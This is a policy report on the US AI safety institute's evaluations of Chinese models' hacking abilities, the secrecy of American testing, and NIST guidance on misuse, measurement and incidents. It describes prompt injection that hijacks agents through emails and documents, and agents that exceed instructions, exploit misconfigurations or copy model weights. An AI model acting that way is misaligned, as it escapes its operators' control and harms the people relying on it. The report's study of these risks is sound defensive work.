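| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 75.3 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
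| GPQA-Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

Both Chinese models trail much further on PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test, than on the public SWE-Bench Verified. They could have learned material resembling the public test, or PortBench could just be harder. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model's general abilities level with those of an American model from December 2025 and its hacking abilities level with those of one from February 2026, which put it roughly four to six months behind.

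GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, and none of the public attacks that CAISI tried could hijack it when it worked as an agent. But it never refused any of ten tasks that asked for a working attack without stating a malicious purpose. Anyone running the model on their own computers can also remove the refusals.

UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, seven days after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 and four days before it was due to release the weights. This was much faster than the Sonnet report, and early enough to warn defenders before anyone could download the model.

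Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2 in the same exercise. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models did so on about half of the 41 tasks. The institutes also tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and deliberately included a route for the attacker, so the result shows a threat to small, poorly protected companies more than to well-defended ones.

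Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports Z.ai's own figures for ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent.

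NIST published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 after the weights came out. Japan's AI safety institute released another on 30 October. The institute found that the model's ability to write attack code had more than doubled since GLM-5.2, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). That makes Z.ai's figure easier to believe, since CAISI had measured the older model at 21.4 percent.

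### What stopped in June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI innovation and security. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, referred to reports that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI continue its work and publish "to the extent possible". Budd had therefore raised the matter by June, although ABC News dates the first questions from Congress to August.

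The assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all appeared after the reported order, and NIST has continued to publish the office's guidance, so ABC News was too broad when it also reported in November that the office "has stopped publishing its research". Testing continued too, as the joint exercise on Kimi K3 shows.

All three assessments concern Chinese models, so the halt seems to apply to reports on American ones. The last report on an American model in NIST's incomplete list is the o1 evaluation of December 2024. The long gap after it suggests that public reports on American models had lapsed well before the White House stepped in. The order may have affected future reports more, since CAISI had signed agreements with three new developers only five weeks earlier.

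CAISI still published some information about American models, because it used them for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report gives a score for each one. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment, published six days later, gives averages for the best American models without naming them.

### A framework nobody outside can read

The June order created a separate system for testing American models. Budd's letter describes a classified process for measuring the models' hacking abilities, under the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. These three officials, none of whom is in the Commerce Department, also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

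The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government asks the developer of a model above the threshold for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", companies that get to use it early. This could be a real improvement on the limited access of 2024. But the order gives no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for choosing the partners.

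On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework that the order required. It did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tests cover cybersecurity. The Strategic Vision covers a much wider range of risks. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, though the public may not hear the results.

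Security is a decent reason for some secrecy. Criminals can learn from a detailed report which model to use and which safeguards fail, and developers can train on published test questions. CAISI's experience with PortBench shows how useful an unpublished test can be. The NSA also knows more about real attacks than a small civilian office does. Budd, who wanted more publication, praised the NSA's expertise and accepted that foreign governments might try to steal or sabotage American technology.

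Budd favoured publishing because open findings help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese products. The Federation of American Scientists was more worried about mistakes, because the NSA director helps to set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert in a position to catch an error. The group proposed giving part of the job to federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. It conceded that this would take extra time and resources, but thought the burden manageable.

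Withholding attack methods and test questions is much easier to justify than withholding every result. In 2024 UK AISI kept its biology findings private and published the rest, and CAISI reports PortBench scores without releasing the tasks. Anyone with enough computing power can download a Chinese open-weight model and check CAISI's findings, but very few outsiders can test an American model before its release. The government therefore publishes nothing about the models on which its testers have the most to add. A foreign reader may also reasonably wonder whether an office that publishes only on its rivals' products would report equally bad news about American ones.

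### The research behind the tests

Under Goal 1, the institute also promised research into safety guidelines, tools and techniques. Most of the office's publications in this area concern measurement and security. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises a paper that CAISI wrote with UK AISI, the security company Gray Swan and several leading developers. The paper uses data from a public contest to attack AI agents. CAISI has also built a private test in which emails, calendar entries or documents contain instructions meant to hijack an agent, and a system that automatically searches for attacks suited to each model.

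This work addresses the second of the Strategic Vision's five gaps, the immaturity of testing methods. The fourth gap, the lack of understanding of how a model's design shapes its behaviour, has received much less attention. No project on NIST's list is clearly devoted to it, which is unsurprising given the office's budget and present mandate.

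## Publishing guidance and building a network

The second and third goals of the Strategic Vision are linked because AISI planned to publish advice on measuring and reducing risk and counted on the Consortium and partner governments to spread it. The first real test of this plan was a set of guidelines on the deliberate misuse of AI models.

### What the misuse guidance asked of developers

AISI released the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), that July. It covers uses such as building biological weapons, attacking computer networks and making sexual images of real people without their consent. It leaves out bias, false answers and accidents.

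The draft has seven objectives and 21 practices, which cover a model from planning until after its release. For example, a developer might worry that criminals will use its next model to break into company networks. Under the draft, before training, the developer writes a "threat profile" describing the attackers, what they would need from the model and the harm they could do. It estimates the new model's abilities from those of existing models and decides how much risk it will accept. It also protects the model from theft, and delays training if it can't. After training, it tests the model and releases it only if the remaining risk is within the level it accepted. After release, it watches for misuse, protects employees who report problems, promises not to sue outside researchers who act in good faith, and publishes regular reports.

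The draft suggests that developers start with cheap tests that are easier than the real crime. A model that fails the easier task probably can't manage the harder one, so the developer can stop there. Passing proves little, so the developer should then run slower, more expensive tests. Red-teaming relies on similar reasoning. If well-equipped outside experts fail to misuse a model, criminals with fewer resources will probably fail too. Where criminals might have more time or skill than the experts, the developer should make the experts' task easier, for example by splitting it into pieces.

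The draft's weak point is that each company chooses its own limit. The draft sets no figure. Companies are supposed to weigh benefits against risks, and they can revise the limit when the expected benefits grow. A company could therefore loosen its limit just when it most wanted to launch. The main protection against this is that each practice comes with a list of records, such as test methods and results, that would let other people check what the company had done.

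### What the second draft changed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. EPIC (2024), a privacy group that belonged to the Consortium, called for "actionable" ways to reduce risk. SIIA, a software trade association, wanted AISI to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. IAPS, a think tank, asked for objectives that followed a model's life from first assessment to incident analysis.

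AISI published the second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), on 15 January 2025. It adds a diagram showing where the objectives fit in a model's life cycle, advice for other businesses such as cloud providers and app stores, and long appendices on measurement, chemical and biological risks, and hacking. It also changes several of the original practices.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
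|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to the model's expected abilities, considering the company's tolerance for risk |
| Theft of the model | Adjust or halt development until the risk is under control and within the company's thresholds | Adjust or halt development until the risk is under control |
| Release | If the risk is too high, consider modifying, delaying or cancelling the release | If the risk is too high, consider modifying or delaying the release |
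| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Treat independence as one factor in choosing the team |
| Sharing records | Give them to independent people who can expose failings | Share them with other companies in the supply chain, "as appropriate" |

These changes mostly loosen the advice, and the loss of thresholds matters most. An outsider can check a test result against a written limit, but a company that has promised only "appropriate" safeguards can defend almost any decision. But SIIA had a point about immature methods, because a precise limit is of little use when nobody can measure the risk precisely. The second draft is also stricter in places, as it asks developers to test models during training as well as afterwards, and to compare their earlier predictions of risk with what happened.

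AISI also put more weight on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what criminals can already do with other tools. This correction is sensible because a model that repeats the contents of a chemistry textbook adds little danger. But the other tools include existing AI models, so if every developer compares its new model with the last one on the market, a series of small increases in risk could add up to a large one without any company finding a problem.

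The revision benefited developers of open-weight models. The new draft says more about how the guidelines apply to them and suggests offering a model through an online service before releasing its weights, which nobody can recall afterwards. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

Five days after the second draft came out, Trump rescinded the executive order that the draft cited as part of its basis. AISI still kept the comment period open until 15 March, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) praised the additions on the supply chain. NIST seems never to have issued a final version. Its list of the institute's output includes the second draft but no successor, and although the list is incomplete, it would probably include the final text of the institute's best-known guidance.

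### Did developers follow it?

There is little public evidence that developers used the guidance. Such evidence would also be hard to interpret, because the first draft's endnotes cite safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written. A company could therefore follow many of the practices without having learned them from AISI. The fixes that Anthropic and OpenAI credited to the institute came from its tests of their products.

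Kelly had expected customers to press suppliers to adopt the guidance. A bank's technology chief, for example, might use it to question a supplier. Customers could still do this with a draft, but a supplier can easily reply that the text is provisional and that the government has turned to other priorities.

### Later guidance on measurement

Most of the institute's later guidance concerns how to test AI systems and interpret the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft on tests that software can run and score by itself. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026.

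A companion publication on the statistics, AI 800-3, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those 100 questions is exactly 80 percent. But if the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, a 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy on the whole set runs from about 72 to 88 percent, so another model that scored 84 might be no better.

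AI 800-3 recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical formulas, for estimates of this kind. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is βᵢ + uⱼ, where βᵢ reflects the model's ability and uⱼ reflects how easy the question is. The evaluator treats the values of uⱼ as random draws from the larger population, so the margin of error allows for the chance that the questions used are unusually easy or hard. This method can give more precise estimates than simple averages, but only if the formula suits the data. CAISI used a closely related method to compare DeepSeek V4 with American models.

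Another publication, AI 800-4, covers monitoring AI systems after release. According to NIST, it describes current practices and difficulties, drawing on workshops with practitioners and a literature review. A good survey is useful because no test before release can anticipate everything that millions of users will try, but surveying practices is an earlier step than telling companies how to monitor their products.

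The newest draft, SP 2400-801, deals with "uplift", or how much more a person can do with AI than without it. NIST opened it for comment on 24 November, with a deadline of 22 February (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Researchers usually measure uplift by giving one group of people access to a model and another group only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and comparing how well they do. This measures real danger more closely than the multiple-choice biology questions AISI gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, since someone who wants to make a weapon also needs equipment and practical skill. But researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they must choose a harmless task and argue that it is similar enough.

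The institute's work on AI agents covers both security and commerce. NIST says its agent standards initiative should help people adopt agents with confidence, keep the agents secure, and let different companies' products work together. NIST has also asked the public how to measure and improve agent security. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects this request to lead to more detailed guidance, according to its article *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. A manager elsewhere in the agency said in May 2026 that a cybersecurity profile for AI should appear that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

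### Practices for agents that exceed their instructions

In October 2026 CAISSI published much more direct advice on reducing risk with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is written for companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

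The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. For example, the agent might contact outsiders or make a payment without permission. Obeying instructions that an attacker hid in an email does not count, because someone did instruct the agent. The agencies also want companies to learn from near-misses.

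There are ten voluntary practices, in five stages:

1. **Prepare:** build technical controls, and train staff to respond.
2. **Detect:** monitor agents for unexpected activity, and make sure the monitors themselves work.
3. **Respond:** preserve evidence, and stop the activity.
4. **Recover:** check and strengthen containment before restarting the agents.
5. **Report:** tell affected parties, the government and the public.

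The agencies' technical advice is that companies should give an agent only the access its task requires, run it on single-use infrastructure where possible, and limit its network connections to an approved list. Companies should pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy a model's weights. The agencies also tell them to assume in their planning that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

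This advice covers accidental harm, which the misuse guidelines left out. It also shows that the office can work on the loss of human control even though its mandate does not mention it. The NSA's involvement probably helped, since it let the office treat this as a national security problem.

The practices came out of a wider effort. America's AI Action Plan directed NIST to help include AI in the standards and methods that incident response teams use. At a workshop in May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. They planned to start with separate work on each. More than 400 people attended the workshop, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin announcing the workshop report. The next steps it lists include updating NIST's general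 advice on cybersecurity incidents and possibly creating new resources for model developers.

The Strategic Vision promised guidance on both measuring and reducing risk, and the institute has done better on measurement. It has published steadily on testing, while its broadest attempt to tell developers how to reduce risk stalled as a draft. This is partly because measurement suits NIST's expertise. Measurement is also safer politically, because the institute can publish a paper on margins of error without asking any company to postpone a launch, and NetChoice would struggle to call such a paper a back door to regulation. The October practices are an important exception, though they cover a narrower problem than misuse and came only after the danger had become hard to ignore.

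### The Consortium and outside evaluators

The Consortium was supposed to give the institute expertise it could not afford to hire, and to pass the institute's advice on to companies and campaigners. Members contributed through task forces and by commenting on drafts, as EPIC did. The arrangement had limits, since EPIC had to send its views in writing like any member of the public.

None of the six duties in CAISI's mandate since June 2025 concerns the Consortium. CAISI has consulted people in other ways, including the workshops behind AI 800-4 and the large meeting on incidents. Workshops are cheap and bring in people who never joined the Consortium. But a group that meets once can't easily check whether CAISI took its advice, while a standing body with civil society members could at least have kept asking what happened to its recommendations.

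The institute also wanted a field of third-party evaluators, independent organisations that could test models and audit developers. The second misuse draft says they can help set standards for managing misuse and make audits more reliable, and it calls on government agencies to foster "a robust ecosystem" of them. Such organisations could do much of the testing that the office cannot afford.

So far the help has been modest. The October practices encourage companies to work with independent auditors and evaluators. According to NIST, CAISI has also signed a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying private data and models without exposing them. These tools could let outsiders test a model without the developer handing it over. But under US law, an agency may contribute staff, equipment and facilities to such an agreement but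 may not pay its partner. Evaluators therefore still need another source of income, and they become less independent if that income comes from the developers they test.

### The International Network

Raimondo announced the International Network on the day the Strategic Vision appeared but said little about how it would work. The participants in the Princeton listening session asked for more clarity. Five days after that session, on 18 September 2024, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* gave the dates of the network's first meeting, 20 and 21 November in San Francisco.

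The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* lists the network's ten initial members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. Each member would send technical experts from its safety institute or a similar government-backed scientific office. The experts were to agree on priorities and start working together before the AI Action Summit in Paris the following February. People from companies, universities and civil society would join parts of the meeting.

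Three members, the United States, Britain and Singapore, had already begun practising joint testing on Meta's Llama 3.1 that autumn. But Trump had won the presidential election two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, so its American hosts were planning work that another administration would have to carry out. AISI took no part in the later Paris summit.

The network continues as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, having dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the American institute did. It has since published a list of key practices and open questions on measurement. NIST includes the list among its own news, so the United States evidently remains involved. CAISI's most visible foreign partnership, however, is with UK AISI. Two institutes that trust each other can work much faster than a group of ten, and these two have jointly tested Kimi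 K3 and studied attacks on AI agents.

American aims have changed more than the network has. In the Strategic Vision, the institute hoped that scientific cooperation would lay a basis for international AI governance. The argument for cooperation is that models cross borders easily, so a dangerous one released in any country can harm people everywhere, and that governments will struggle to agree on their findings if they test in different ways. In the U.S. Department of Commerce announcement, Raimondo said she wanted safety, security and trust to underpin "the rules of the road on AI".

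Under its June 2025 mandate, the office is to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation. The reasoning is that American companies lead the market and so bear much of the cost of other countries' rules, which may also slow them in competition with China. Writing the technical standards gives a country's industry an advantage, and the administration wants the United States to write them.

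In principle the network can serve both aims, because governments can share a test and still set different passing marks, as in Gregory Allen's example. Common tests would also save American companies money where foreign rules already exist, because the companies would not have to repeat testing for each regulator.

A shared test also makes regulation easier, since a government can write it into law and add a passing mark. An American official who helps design a good test may therefore be helping to build rules that the official's own office has orders to resist. Countries will probably find it easier to agree on subjects such as statistics and test design than on which risks to measure and how much risk is too much.
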